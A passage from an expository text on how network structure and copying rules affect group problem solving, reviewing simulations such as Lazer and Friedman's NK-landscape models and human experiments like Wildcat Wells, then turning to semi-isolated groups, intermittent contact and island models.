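|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 8.62 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 9.25 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 9.76 |

One round of separate search helps exactly as much as removing the link between A and B, and each further round adds less than the one before. But searching separately also leaves B and C with their low payoffs for longer.

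The starting points favour the line. If A had started at 111, everyone in the full network would have reached 10 in one round, and the line could have taken two. With only three agents, the example also doesn't show the early lead that full networks have in larger groups.

### What happens with 100 agents

In Lazer and Friedman's simulations, the full network loses almost all its variety in the first round. Every agent sees all 100 starting solutions, and 99 agents copy the best one. The agent that already has it tries one change. The group is left with two solutions if that change succeeds and one if it fails.

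From then on, the full network climbs quickly. When 100 agents with the same solution each try one of 20 possible changes at random, the chance that they all miss any particular change is (19/20)^100, or about 0.6%. They almost always find the best available change, and everyone adopts it in the next round. This is why the network leads early on. But the agents are all making the same climb, which starts from whichever random solution scored highest and ends at a nearby peak. That peak may not be a high one, even though the climb started from the best of 100 random solutions.

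Agents in a line make many separate climbs at once. A solution can spread by at most one agent in each direction per round, so after 16 rounds it can have reached no more than 33 of the 100 agents. At that point, the lines in Lazer and Friedman's simulations still held about 13 different solutions on average. Neighbouring agents tend to share a solution, while agents far apart work on different ones. Where two groups meet, the better solution gradually replaces the worse one, but agents farther from the border have time to improve theirs before it reaches them. The final result is closer to the best of many climbs than to the outcome of one.

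The line starts slowly, however, because for many rounds most of its agents can't see the best solution in the group. Its average score passed that of the full network after about round 18, though the exact round applies only to Lazer and Friedman's settings. A group that must stop before then does better with everyone in contact, and for deadlines of intermediate length, moderately connected networks did best. Eighteen rounds would take under three weeks if each trial takes a day, and a year and a half if each takes a month.

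These scores are all averages over the group, which makes copying look better than it would if only the best solution counted. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, measured both the average and the best solution. They placed 16 agents on a rugged surface of 100 by 100 cells, where each agent could see the adjacent cells and some more distant cells that matched its skill. When the agents could communicate only by copying, the line did better than the full network, as Lazer and Friedman had found. The full network's best solution was also worse than the best that 16 agents found working alone.

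Working alone gives more climbs and so a better chance that one of them ends at a high peak. The agents who end at low peaks stay there, however, and the group's average suffers. Akçakır and colleagues give the example of an engineering team that needs only one member to find a breakthrough design, and contrast it with bees gathering food, where one bee's success matters little if the others come back with nothing. For a team like that, constant copying can be worse than no contact at all. (The agents did better in the full network when they used their links to help one another search instead of only to copy.)

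### Distance, density and slower looking

The full network has more links than the line and shorter distances between agents. To separate these two effects, Lazer and Friedman added shortcuts between distant agents while keeping the density of links constant. The final score fell as the number of shortcuts rose. A few shortcuts are enough to lower the score, because they let a solution spread to a part of the network that was working on a different one.

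Barkoczi and Galesic found the same tendency across ten networks of 100 agents. In nine of them, every agent had 19 contacts, so these networks had the same number of links, arranged differently. Each agent looked at the solutions of three randomly chosen contacts and copied the best one if it beat its own. On a rugged landscape with N = 15 and K = 7, groups scored higher when the longest distance between any two members was greater, with a correlation of 0.83. Several of the networks had the same longest distance, though, so the correlation rests on fewer than ten distinct values. Groups also did better in the end when their members looked at three contacts rather than nine.

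In Lazer and Friedman's random networks, the final score first rose and then fell as they added links. It rose at first only because the sparsest networks break into separate pieces. If 100 agents have an average of three links each, placed at random, about five will typically have none. These agents never hear of the group's best solution, and their low scores pull down the average. Once a network is connected, more links make the final result worse, so the initial rise doesn't show that a moderate amount of communication is best in itself. The line does well with fewer than two links per agent because it connects everyone.

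Agents can also slow the spread of solutions by looking at one another less often. Lazer and Friedman had them compare solutions only every few rounds and search on their own in between. This worsened the early result but improved the long-run one, much as the three agents gained from a few rounds of separate search. This is probably the easier remedy for the head of the laboratory, because she can move from daily to monthly reports without deciding who may talk to whom.

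Lazer and Friedman's agents also reached better solutions in the long run when they copied with a 20% error rate than when they copied perfectly. An imperfect copy differs slightly from the neighbour's solution, so copying also produces new solutions.

Boroomand and Smaldino (2023), in *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving*, studied this effect in more detail. In their model, an agent copying a neighbour keeps each digit of its old solution with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.2 and the two solutions differ in ten digits, the agent keeps two of its own on average. In teams of 100 agents on landscapes with N = 20 and K = 10, final scores rose as they raised the probability from 0 to 0.5, but the teams took longer to agree and tried more changes.

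Copying errors also changed which network was best. With few errors, sparse networks led to better solutions, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulations, but with many errors the full network could beat the line. Frequent errors already kept the solutions varied, so the line's slowness was mostly a disadvantage, and its agents often ran out of time when the simulation stopped at 200 rounds. A group seems to need some limit on copying, but adding a second limit when the first is already strong may only cause delay.

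### Smooth problems and very rugged ones

In Lazer and Friedman's simulations, both the line and the full network reached the top of smooth landscapes (K = 0), and the full network got there sooner. But when they raised K to just 1, the line found better solutions in the long run. Fast copying can therefore lead to worse solutions even when a problem is not very complicated.

The line's advantage over the full network is largest at intermediate values of K and shrinks towards zero at both ends of the scale. Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf found this in *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014), where they ran the model with every value of K from 0 to 19, with 100 runs on each of 100 landscapes per value. They counted how often at least one agent found the best solution, because a group searching for something like an effective drug wants the best answer and not a good average.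 The line's advantage at K = 1 is therefore probably small, at least by this measure.

On the most rugged landscapes, the line loses its advantage because knowing a good solution no longer helps an agent find a better one. If 100 agents each test one new solution per round for 50 rounds, they see at most 5,000 of the 1,048,576 solutions, or about half of one percent. When K = 19, those tests are effectively random draws, so the group will almost certainly miss the best solution whatever its network.

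Herrmann and colleagues found the same pattern when agents had to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The network made little difference with very few cities or with close to 20, and the most difference in between. This makes the pattern less likely to be specific to NK landscapes. It also means that an experiment can fail to find any effect of the network because its task was too easy or too hard.

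### The assumptions behind the result

The result depends heavily on the order in which agents copy and search. In Lazer and Friedman's model, an agent that sees a better solution copies it at once, even if it could have improved its own. Suppose the three agents in the example copied only when no single change would help. In the full network, B would then keep searching from 011 until it found 111, whatever solution A had. A, stuck at 000, would copy 111, and the group would always end up at 10 instead of staying at 6.

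Copying can still make firms more alike when they search on their own first. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) simulated 100 firms on landscapes with 48 choices and let each firm learn from others only when no change to a single choice would improve its position. When the firms then copied the best competitor they could see, a measure of how much they differed from one another fell by 0.140 over the second stage of the simulation. It fell by only 0.060 when they instead chose from a shared catalogue of practices common to several leading firms, after checking how well each practice would fit.

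Almirall and Tucci point out that these two arrangements differ in several respects, so the gap does not isolate the effect of copying a single leader. They also did not compare the line with the full network. Their simulation does not show how much of Lazer and Friedman's result would remain if agents searched first, but firms in it that searched first still became more alike.

Whom agents copy also matters. When Barkoczi and Galesic had agents adopt the most common solution among the contacts they looked at, if it was better than their own, well-connected networks did better than poorly connected ones.

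Lazer and Friedman also assumed that agents change one choice at a time. An agent at 000 could reach 111 in one step if it could change all three choices at once. Larger jumps are harder to get right on a larger problem because there are many more possibilities. With 20 choices, 20 solutions are one change away, but 21,699 are within five changes, and most of them are worse than a solution near a peak.

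Boroomand and Smaldino included agents that could change up to five choices at once. On rugged problems, these agents reached higher scores than agents that changed one at a time. Given unlimited time, they would always find the best solution because they would eventually leave any lower peak, but the search could take arbitrarily long. Settling early therefore delays these agents, whereas Lazer and Friedman's agents can't leave the peak they settle on.

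Finally, the agents start from random and therefore varied solutions. If A, B and C had all begun at 000, they would have stayed at 6 in both the line and the full network. According to Smaldino and colleagues, in other simulations on NK landscapes, groups with more varied starting solutions reached better answers to complex problems.

Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, separate two kinds of variety that this assumption does not distinguish. Agents can differ in what they know, meaning which solutions they have and how well these perform, and in their ability to get from one solution to another. The agents of 2007 differ only in what they know, because they all search by the same rule. Most of that difference comes from their random starting solutions. With 20 choices, two random solutions differ on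 ten of them on average, whereas two agents that start from the same solution can differ on at most two after the first round. The line network would slow the spread of solutions in both cases, but there would be much less variety to preserve if the agents started from the same solution.

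## When does fast sharing help instead of hurt?

The main evidence against Lazer and Friedman's result comes from experiments with people. Mason and Watts (2012, *Collaborative learning in networks*) ran 256 web-based games in which groups of 16 searched a hidden landscape for its highest point. Groups whose networks spread information slowly did worse than groups whose networks spread it quickly, the opposite of what happened with Lazer and Friedman's simulated agents.

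### Sixteen players and a hidden peak

In the game, Wildcat Wells, each player picks a spot on a map and learns how many points it is worth. The map has one high peak, and random bumps around it create lower ones. Nearby spots usually have similar values, as on an NK landscape. In each of the 15 rounds, all 16 players choose at the same time, and each then sees the choices and scores of three others. Every guess earns points, including the early ones.

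Mason and Watts compared eight networks in which every player had exactly three contacts, so the networks had the same number of links and differed only in how these were arranged. The average path length ran from 2.20 steps in the most efficient network to 3.87 in the least efficient. In a later study that repeated the game with AI agents, He and colleagues also reanalysed 232 of the original games and found that a group's average payoff per guess fell by 4.65 points for each extra step of path length. The difference between the two extreme networks is therefore about 8 points, in a game where the best spot is worth about 100.

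The strength of this result depends on whether one counts games or networks. If each game is a separate piece of evidence, a slope this steep would arise by chance about once in a hundred times. But there were only eight networks, and any peculiarity of one network affects every game played on it. When He and colleagues used the eight network averages instead, the probability rose to about one in twelve. The games are therefore moderate evidence that efficient networks help, and rather stronger evidence that they do not cause the harm Lazer and Friedman's simulations would suggest.

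The eight networks were also fairly similar. None was fully connected or arranged in a line, whereas path lengths in Lazer and Friedman's networks ranged from 1 to about 34. This difference doesn't resolve the disagreement, because Lazer and Friedman also found that shortcuts lower the final score when the number of links stays the same.

Mason and Watts attribute their result to the players' decisions about when to explore, which depended on the network, strategic considerations and how much the different peaks were worth. Players in efficient networks explored more than players in inefficient ones, the opposite of what Lazer and Friedman's agents do. This may be because, as Barkoczi and Galesic point out, players were disproportionately likely to copy a spot when two or all three of their contacts were already on it.

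When a player's contacts are also in contact with each other, they tend to end up in the same place, and the player sees them agree and joins them. When the contacts belong to different parts of the network, they search different parts of the map and seldom agree, so the player keeps looking. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) interpret both studies this way in *Facts and Figuring*. They suggest that the number of steps between people matters less than clustering, the degree to which a person's contacts are also each other's contacts. Lazer and Friedman's full network is both efficient and as clustered as a network can be, while an efficient network in which each person has three contacts need not be clustered at all.

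### One peak or several

An earlier experiment, Mason, Jones and Goldstone's *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups* (2005), varied the problem as well as the network. Groups of students, typically about twelve, guessed numbers between 0 and 100. A hidden curve gave each number a score of up to 50, and the computer added random noise to the scores. After each of 15 rounds, the students saw their contacts' guesses and scores. In some games the curve had one peak, and in others it had three, one somewhat higher than the rest.

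There were four kinds of network. In the full network, everyone saw everyone else. The lattice was a ring with a few extra links between people two places apart, the small-world network was a ring with a few links between people farther apart, and the random network linked people at random. The last three had about the same number of links. The table gives the share of students whose guesses were close to the highest peak, averaged over the rounds.

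| Network | Average path length | One peak | Three peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 | 82% | 53% |
| Random | 2.57 | 77% | 40% |
| Small-world | 2.61 | 80% | 67% |
| Lattice | 3.08 | 66% | 43% |

With one peak, the lattice did worst, and the other three networks did about equally well. This is what one would expect if news of a good guess spreads most slowly through a lattice and the delay has no benefit.

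With three peaks, the small-world groups did best by a wide margin. Their first member also reached the highest peak sooner, after 3.5 guesses on average compared with 5.1 in the full network, even though everyone in the full network had more information. The full-network groups had probably crowded around one of the lower peaks.

Slow sharing did not help in general, however. The lattice had the longest paths but did no better than the full network. Path length also can't explain why the small-world network did so much better than the random one, since the two had paths of almost equal length. The small-world networks in the experiment had hardly any clustering, so it is doubtful that they worked for the reason Mason and colleagues had expected, which was that clusters would search separately while shortcuts spread the results.

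One experiment in Mason, Jones and Goldstone's longer article, *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), offered groups two equally good solutions. Members of a group still tended to end up at the same one, so people evidently gather around each other's answers even when there is no advantage in it. This copying does the group no harm when the neglected answer is no better. In a recent review, *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney interpret the 2008 results to mean that dense networks do best on smooth problems and networks with longer paths do best on rugged ones. That matches Lazer and Friedman's pattern but leaves Mason and Watts's result unexplained.

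### Sharing facts and sharing theories

Most problems outside the laboratory require people to gather facts and work out what they imply, not just choose an option and see its score. An engineer who wants to cut the cost of a production line, for example, needs facts about machines, orders and wages. Shore and colleagues designed an experiment that recorded fact-gathering and interpretation separately.

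Groups of 16 had 25 minutes to work out who would carry out a fictional terrorist attack, on what target, in which country and when. Each person began with two clues and could search a stock of 69 to 83 facts by keyword once a minute. They could pass clues to their contacts and look up the answers those contacts had registered. Each of the four answers earned 15 cents for every minute it was registered and correct, so people could earn more by entering a theory early and revising it. Nobody learned during the game whether an answer was right. The analysis covers 352 people in 51 runs.

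The researchers compared four networks. The "caveman" network has four tight groups of four people, with a few links between the groups. The hierarchy has similar groups in a centralized arrangement. The rewired caveman network replaces some links inside the groups with shortcuts across the network. In the ring, each person has only two contacts, who are not linked to each other. The figures below are statistical estimates for a group's first run, on the same set of clues. "Repeated finds" is the average number of times group members found each fact.

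| Network | Clustering | Average path length | Repeated finds | Different theories | Group's pay per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveman | 0.67 | 2.47 | 4.0 | 35 | $3.92 |
| Hierarchy | 0.73 | 2.81 | 4.1 | 36 | $3.66 |
| Rewired caveman | 0.30 | 1.99 | 4.2 | 41 | $3.56 |
| Ring | 0 | 4.00 | 4.8 | 41 | $3.26 |

People in tight groups wasted less effort searching for facts because they knew what their contacts had already found and looked for something else. But they also knew what their contacts believed, and the clustered networks produced about six fewer theories than the other two networks. People in clustered positions copied their contacts' theories more often, and the theories they copied were more likely to be wrong.

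Clustering thus increased one kind of exploration and reduced the other. The caveman groups earned the most, significantly more than the rewired caveman and ring groups but not reliably more than the hierarchy. In this task, more efficient searching apparently mattered more than the loss of theories. The reverse might have been true for a puzzle whose facts were easy to find but hard to interpret. The ring also did poorly partly because its members had two contacts each, while members of the other networks mostly had three or four.

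Path length again fails to predict which groups did well, since the networks with the shortest and longest paths came third and last. Shore and colleagues suggest that a group searching for facts should share its raw information freely while its members keep their working theories to themselves. For example, the laboratory head could ask engineers to report their measurements daily, but not which set-up they currently favour.

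### Copying the best and copying the most common

Mason and Watts's players seem to have copied solutions that their contacts agreed on, while Lazer and Friedman's agents copied the highest-scoring solution. Barkoczi and Galesic tested whether this difference alone could reverse the effect of the network. Their agents looked at three contacts and copied either the best solution or the most common one, if it beat their own.

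On rugged landscapes, which networks did better depended on the rule agents used to copy each other. When agents copied the best solution, poorly connected networks did better, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulations. When agents copied the most common solution, well-connected networks did better, and scores fell as the longest distance between two members grew, with a correlation of -0.77. Barkoczi and Galesic found the same reversal on the kind of landscape used in Mason and Watts's game.

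An agent that copies the most common solution among its contacts is unlikely to adopt a discovery while it is rare, but much more likely to once it is established. Suppose that one in ten of an agent's contacts holds the best solution, the rest all hold different ones, and the agent looks at three contacts. An agent that copies the best solution it sees needs to meet at least one holder, which has a probability of 1 - 0.9³, or 27%. An agent that copies the most common solution needs to meet at least two, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Once half the contacts hold the best solution, the probabilities are 88% and 50%.

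At the start, when almost every agent holds a different random solution, no solution is the most common, so everyone has to search alone. On the first evening, no two of the seven engineers had the same set-up, so under this rule none would have copied the present line, even with daily reports. The three who were one change away from the best solution would have had time to find it.

With so much variety already in the group, a slow network adds little and delays the spread of good solutions. Barkoczi and Galesic conclude that the network should offset the copying rule, slowing down agents who copy the best and speeding up agents who wait for agreement.

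On the rugged landscapes, copying the most common of three solutions did better than copying the best of three in every network tested. It also did better than never copying, so the advantage did not come only from more exploration. Copying the best gave higher scores early on, and on a smooth landscape it reached the top soonest. Copying the most common solution worked less well when agents looked at nine contacts instead of three, because larger samples show more accurately which solutions are popular and so agents settle on a solution sooner.

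This plausibly explains Mason and Watts's result but doesn't test the explanation directly. Barkoczi and Galesic acknowledge that they don't know exactly which rules the players followed. The players could also copy a spot roughly by choosing one next to it.

An experiment supports the other half of the argument. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions in which data scientists tried to improve statistical models while sharing their solutions through efficient or inefficient networks. Participants searched greedily and adopted only solutions better than their own, much as Lazer and Friedman's agents do. In every trial, the groups with inefficient networks found better solutions. The contrast with Wildcat Wells fits the idea that the copying rule determines whether fast sharing helps or hurts, though the tasks and participants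 also differed.

### Scientists who share evidence instead of answers

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about a different kind of model, in which members share data and each draws their own conclusions. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman built on a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal and showed that sharing can do harm here too. How it does so is less obvious, because more data should lead to better conclusions.

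In one model, doctors choose between two treatments for a disease. The old one is known to cure half of all patients. The new one cures either 60% or 40%, and nobody knows which. Each doctor uses the new treatment if they think it is more than 50% likely to be the better one, and otherwise uses the old one. After each round, the doctors update that probability by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, using their own results and those of their contacts. The old treatment's results provide no evidence about the new one, so if every doctor's probability falls below 50%, the group never tries the new treatment again.

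Say the new treatment really does cure 60%. Every cure multiplies a doctor's odds that it is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every failure divides them by 1.5. A doctor who starts with a belief of 55% has odds of 1.22 to 1, so as soon as failures outnumber cures by one, the odds drop below even and the doctor gives up. Let x be the chance that this ever happens to a doctor working alone with one patient per round. The first patient fails to recover with probability 0.4, and the doctor stops. With probability 0.6 the patient recovers, and the doctor must then lose that lead and fall one behind, which has a chance of x². So

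x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

which gives x = 2/3. (The other root, x = 1, does not apply, because cures are more likely than failures.) Two out of three such doctors will abandon the better treatment.

If ten doctors start with the same belief and work apart, the chance that they all give up is (2/3)^10, or 1.7%. If even one persists, that doctor will eventually have a record good enough to convince the others when they compare results. But ten doctors who share every result always hold the same belief, so if one gives up, they all do. There is a 17% chance that six or more of their ten patients fail to recover in the first round, which is enough to end the trials. Including later rounds, the chance that the doctors give up is about 27%.

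Sharing makes each doctor better informed than a doctor working alone, since 27% is much less than 67%. Sharing hurts the group because everyone reacts to the same run of bad luck, and no one is left to find out that it was bad luck. Zollman's own simulations gave scientists different starting beliefs and compared several networks. Scientists in a ring ended up with the better option more often than scientists in a full network, but took longer.

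In a later article, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman discussed a possible historical case. A 1954 study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and for decades most researchers gave up the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Zollman also showed that stubbornness can take the place of poor communication. Scientists with strong initial opinions keep working on their favoured theory through a run of bad results, so they can safely share everything. But when the scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, they disagreed for too long.

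Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied to Zollman in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), running his model over a wider range of settings. They found that less communication improved accuracy only where learning was hard, which required a small community, little data collected by the scientists in each round, and two options close in quality. Elsewhere, scientists in both the ring and the full network nearly always settled on the better option, and those in the full network did so sooner.

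The example of the ten doctors shows why. The table gives the chance of giving up on the better treatment when each doctor sees more patients before revising their beliefs.

| Patients per doctor per round | One doctor working alone | All ten, working apart | All ten, sharing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1.7% | 27% |
| 10 | 27% | about 2 in a million | about 2% |
| 100 | about 2% | negligible | negligible |

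Sharing makes the whole group far more likely to give up when each doctor treats only one patient. If each treats a hundred, a misleading run of results is so unlikely that sharing does almost no harm, and the occasional doctor who would have given up alone continues because of the others' results.

Rosenstock and colleagues agree that the effect exists but object to using it as advice, because no one can say whether a real scientific community falls in the narrow range where it matters. Small fields with expensive experiments and subtle effects seem most likely to fall in that range. Even there, a laboratory head who restricts communication accepts a definite delay to guard against an error that may be unlikely.

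### What decides between fast and slow sharing

Fast copying of solutions seems to do lasting harm only on rugged problems, and not on all of them, at least when scores are accurate. On a smooth problem, slow sharing only delays everyone. On rugged problems, efficient networks did better in Wildcat Wells but worse in the data-science competitions. The doctors' problem has no peaks, and is hard because noisy results make it difficult to tell two options apart.

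Some of the disagreement comes from how long the tasks lasted. Wildcat Wells lasted 15 rounds and paid for every guess, so it rewarded groups that found a good spot early. In Lazer and Friedman's simulations, the full network was also ahead for about the first 15 rounds. Rounds of two such different problems are not directly comparable, but the number guessers were short of time as well. With three peaks, nearly 80% of the small-world groups' members were at the highest one by round nine, while the other networks reached that level only in the last round, if at all. The lattice might have looked better in a longer game. Time cannot fully explain Mason and Watts's result, because it doesn't account for the additional exploring in their efficient networks.

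People also keep exploring without being told to. According to He and colleagues, Mason and Watts's players chose a spot close to one of their contacts' previous choices 54% of the time. The average distance between two players fell from 43 cells to 10 over the game, on a map about 100 cells across, so they gathered in one region but did not all end up on one spot. Lazer and Friedman's full network, by contrast, had only one or two solutions left after the first round. When members' own habits preserve variety, a fast network can spread discoveries without destroying that variety. If each of the doctors gave the new treatment to one patient in twenty regardless of belief, evidence would keep arriving, and a group that shared everything would eventually return to the better treatment.

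A manager can see who talks to whom more easily than how people copy each other or how often they try something new. Barkoczi and Galesic warn that changing the network without considering these habits may not have the intended effect. Cutting contacts could help a team that always adopts its leader's solution, but hold back one that waits for two colleagues to agree on a solution before adopting it.

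Whether fast sharing helps can also depend on whether one scores the average member or the best one. In Brackbill and Centola's competitions, the inefficient networks won on both measures. In simulations by Akçakır and colleagues, the two measures conflicted. Their agents could either copy each other or collaborate, using their different skills to search together from a shared solution. Collaboration found the best solutions but gave the lowest average score, because copying was what brought the rest of the group up to those solutions.

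The conflict disappeared when agents collaborated first and copied later. Over ten rounds, one round of collaboration at the start was enough for the full network to beat the line network on both measures. Its members then needed only one round of copying to all reach the level of the best member.

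## How can a group share findings and still keep different approaches alive?

A laboratory head who worries that her engineers will agree too soon can limit how they share findings without stopping them from sharing. Besides hiring newcomers or mixing fast and slow learners, she can split the engineers into teams that mostly talk among themselves, let everyone compare notes only at intervals, or influence which colleagues they learn from. Programmers who improve software by artificial selection use island models, which combine separate groups with timed exchanges. All of these methods slow the spread of good results so that rival approaches have time to develop, but they can all slow it too much.

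### Semi-isolated groups

Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, replaced March's organizational code with direct learning between members, and divided 280 members into 40 groups of seven. Each member has 100 beliefs and six contacts. In every period, for each belief, she has a 0.3 probability of adopting the majority view among the contacts who are doing better than she is.

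The questions come in sets of five, and a member earns five points for a set only if she answers all five correctly. The value of each belief therefore depends on her other beliefs, as it did on the production line. The highest possible score is 100.

At first, nearly all of a member's contacts belong to her own group. Fang and colleagues then gave each link a fixed chance of being replaced by a random link to another group. A 10% chance replaces about 84 of the organization's 840 links, or about two of the 21 in each group. They ran the model 100 times at each setting, and each run continued until nobody's beliefs changed any more.

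Organizations with about 10% cross-group links reached the highest final scores. As the share rose from there to 100%, where the groups no longer existed, members learned faster but finished with lower scores. With almost no cross-group links, members learned most slowly and finished knowing the least. Fang and colleagues also tested two more extreme cases. The average final score was only 36.7 when everyone had a link to everyone else, and close to zero when the groups had no contact at all.

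To see why both extremes did worse, they tracked how often two members disagreed. With many cross-group links, disagreement vanished quickly, and members then had nothing left to learn from one another. Disagreement lasted longest when groups were nearly isolated, but it helped little because a correct belief in one group seldom reached the others.

Both problems can be severe when members start with random beliefs. Each member has a (1/3)^5, or 1 in 243, chance of getting all five beliefs in a given set right. There are 20 sets, so 92% of members start with a score of zero. In a completely isolated group of seven, the chance that all seven start at zero is (242/243)^140, or 56%. No member of such a group outscores another, so under the model's rules none of them ever learns anything.

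When everyone has a link to everyone, about 22 members start with a score above zero, and the other 258 all see the same 22, so they find the same majority view on each question. Most of those 22 have only one set right, so on a typical question their majority is little better than chance. The organization moves towards the same largely random answers before anyone can discover better ones. In separate groups, members see different colleagues and move towards different answers.

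The published version of the study, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), confirmed the advantage of moderate cross-group linking for problems of varying complexity, for changing environments and for organizations with turnover. But the advantage depends on the majority rule. If members copy only their best-performing contact, it shrinks and can reverse, so that organizations with very few or very many cross-group links do better than those in between. But Barkoczi and Galesic found that slow networks helped agents who copied the best solution they saw, so the effect of a copying rule also seems to depend on the problem.

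By contrast, in the simulation in Kunz's *Group-Level Exploration and Exploitation* (2011), organizations performed better when a large share of their learning took place between groups instead of within them. Each group has a pool of possible actions, tests them directly on the environment and can invent new ones. Exchange between such groups can add options without removing the old ones, which may be why exchange did less harm here than in Fang and colleagues' model.

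### Breaks in communication

The laboratory head could also leave everyone in one team and change only how often they see each other's work. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested this with people. Groups of three looked for the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. Each person could submit a route in each of 17 rounds, which lasted up to 50 seconds. In some groups people saw the others' latest routes every round, in some every third round, and in the rest never.

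The table compares the three conditions. The researchers calculated the two middle columns from the logarithm of one plus a route's extra distance over the shortest possible route, adjusting for the map and the players' ability. A positive number means longer routes than in the groups with contact every third round.

| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Group's best route | Average route | Different routes tried |
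|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | +0.285 | -0.098 | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 0 | 0 | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | +0.074 | +0.351 | 30.5 |

Groups with constant contact had good average routes but found the shortest one least often. Groups without contact found it more often, but their average routes were poor, with an excess distance roughly 40% larger than in groups with intermittent contact, which did well on both measures. The differences of -0.098 and +0.074 and the gap between 48.3% and 44.1% are small enough that they could be due to chance. The evidence that intermittent groups found the shortest route more often than constant-contact groups is only moderately strong, since the estimated effect is about twice its standard error. The evidence that their best routes were shorter is much stronger.

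Intermittent contact helped the leading players as well as the weaker ones. In rounds with contact, the player with the best route in the group improved more than leading players did in the other conditions. The leader had no better route to copy, but could learn from correct stretches in the others' routes that the leader's route lacked. There were more of these stretches after the players had spent two rounds apart. Lazer and Friedman's agents can't learn this way, because they copy a neighbour's whole solution or nothing.

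Players with constant contact came close to the shortest route more often than players with intermittent contact, but were less likely to improve their route from there. Before their group had found the shortest route, players with constant contact had 22 or 23 of the 25 legs right in 18.5% of all rounds, compared with 10.6% for players with intermittent contact. Once that close, players with constant contact improved their route 2.9% of the time, compared with 8.9% for players with intermittent contact.

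Bernstein and colleagues also ran trials in which players could reload their own best route with one click. Reloading improved the average route but cut the number of different routes by 20% to 29%, and the advantage of intermittent contact disappeared. Groups with constant, intermittent and no contact found the shortest route in 39.1%, 39.3% and 38.1% of trials. Having a saved solution apparently discourages exploration much as seeing a colleague's better one does. If the engineers spend the weeks between reports refining their best set-up, the laboratory head will gain little from making the reports less frequent.

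The experiment tested only one kind of problem, groups of three and a single interval between contacts, so it can't show how long breaks should be. People with intermittent contact had no measurable loss in average solution quality over the 17 rounds, whereas Lazer and Friedman's agents did worse at first when they compared solutions less often. The researchers don't expect breaks to help on smooth problems or extremely rugged ones.

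### Learning from near and distant colleagues

In *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006) kept March's code but also let members learn from each other. They gave each member a location and made part of the members' knowledge tacit, so it can pass from person to person but can't be recorded in the code. A member learns from her neighbours first and looks further away only when they have nothing left to teach her.

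Learning from neighbours preserved variety, because different parts of the organization developed different beliefs. Unrestricted learning from distant members made the organization uniform and left the code with little to contribute. So the laboratory head may not preserve variety by writing fewer rules if the engineers can all copy each other directly.

In *Organizational learning with forgetting* (2016), Miller and Martignoni found that slower learning between members is not always better, and that faster learning often helps when members forget some of what they know. Colleagues can then replace knowledge that would otherwise disappear.

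Distance matters for another reason when a problem has several good solutions. March's model and its early extensions have only one set of right answers, so it usually helps to learn from someone who performs better. In *Variety-seeking, learning and performance*, Cattani and Kim (2021) simulated members who face two different sets of right answers. They give the example of the Four Seasons hotel in Paris, where hiring a celebrity chef succeeded because guests expected a Michelin-starred restaurant. In some Asian cities, guests cared more about having a choice of restaurants, and hiring a celebrity chef could have done harm.

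Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions, and the two best sets of answers are all no and all yes. A member's score is the share of her answers that match the closer set. With eight noes and two yeses, she scores 0.8. She meets a colleague with ten yeses and a perfect score, and copies the colleague by changing three of her noes to yes. She now has five of each and scores only 0.5. She would have to change seven of her eight original noes to score above 0.8.

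Cattani and Kim found that learning from a wider range of colleagues helped only up to a point, after which performance fell sharply. How soon this happened depended on the landscape and on how specialized the members were. Better knowledge was often available close by. So even when a group learns of a better solution through a cross-group link, it may do worse if it adopts only part of that solution.

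Aven and Zhang (2016) argue in *Social Distance and Knowledge Transformation* that learning from distant members of a network can also create variety. They say earlier models are wrong to leave out the changes members make to solutions when passing them on. For example, an engineer and an assembly worker use different terms and picture the product differently, so an idea often changes when one explains it to the other. In Aven and Zhang's simulation, which extends Fang and colleagues' model, a solution is less likely to pass between members who are far apart in the network, but more likely to change if it does.

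Under these rules, a company-wide directory of experts can increase variety, whereas earlier models predict that a directory would reduce it. This happens only if members are different enough to misunderstand or adapt what they hear. Their changes resemble the copying errors that helped Lazer and Friedman's agents. A directory that delivered exact, working copies of each solution would not have this effect.

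### Island models

Fang and colleagues compare their semi-isolated groups to the small populations in Sewall Wright's account of evolution. When a large, well-mixed population is at a local peak, the animals are so alike that mating produces more of the same, and most mutations are harmful. Wright argued that a species can escape such a peak more easily if it is divided into small local populations that seldom interbreed, because these can evolve in different directions.

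An island model applies the same idea to a computer search. It divides candidate solutions into several populations, called islands, and improves each one separately through repeated rounds of variation and selection, called generations. The migration interval is the number of generations between exchanges of solutions among islands, and the migration rate is the share of its population that an island sends in each exchange.

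Suppose four islands form a ring, each with 50 candidate programs, and the migration interval is 20 generations and the migration rate is 4%. One cycle runs as follows.

1. On each island, the computer selects some of the better programs as parents and changes or combines them to make new ones.
2. It scores the new programs and keeps the best 50 of the old and new programs on that island.
3. It repeats these two steps for 20 generations without any contact between islands.
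4. It copies the two best programs from each island to the next island in the ring, where they replace the two worst. The next cycle then begins.

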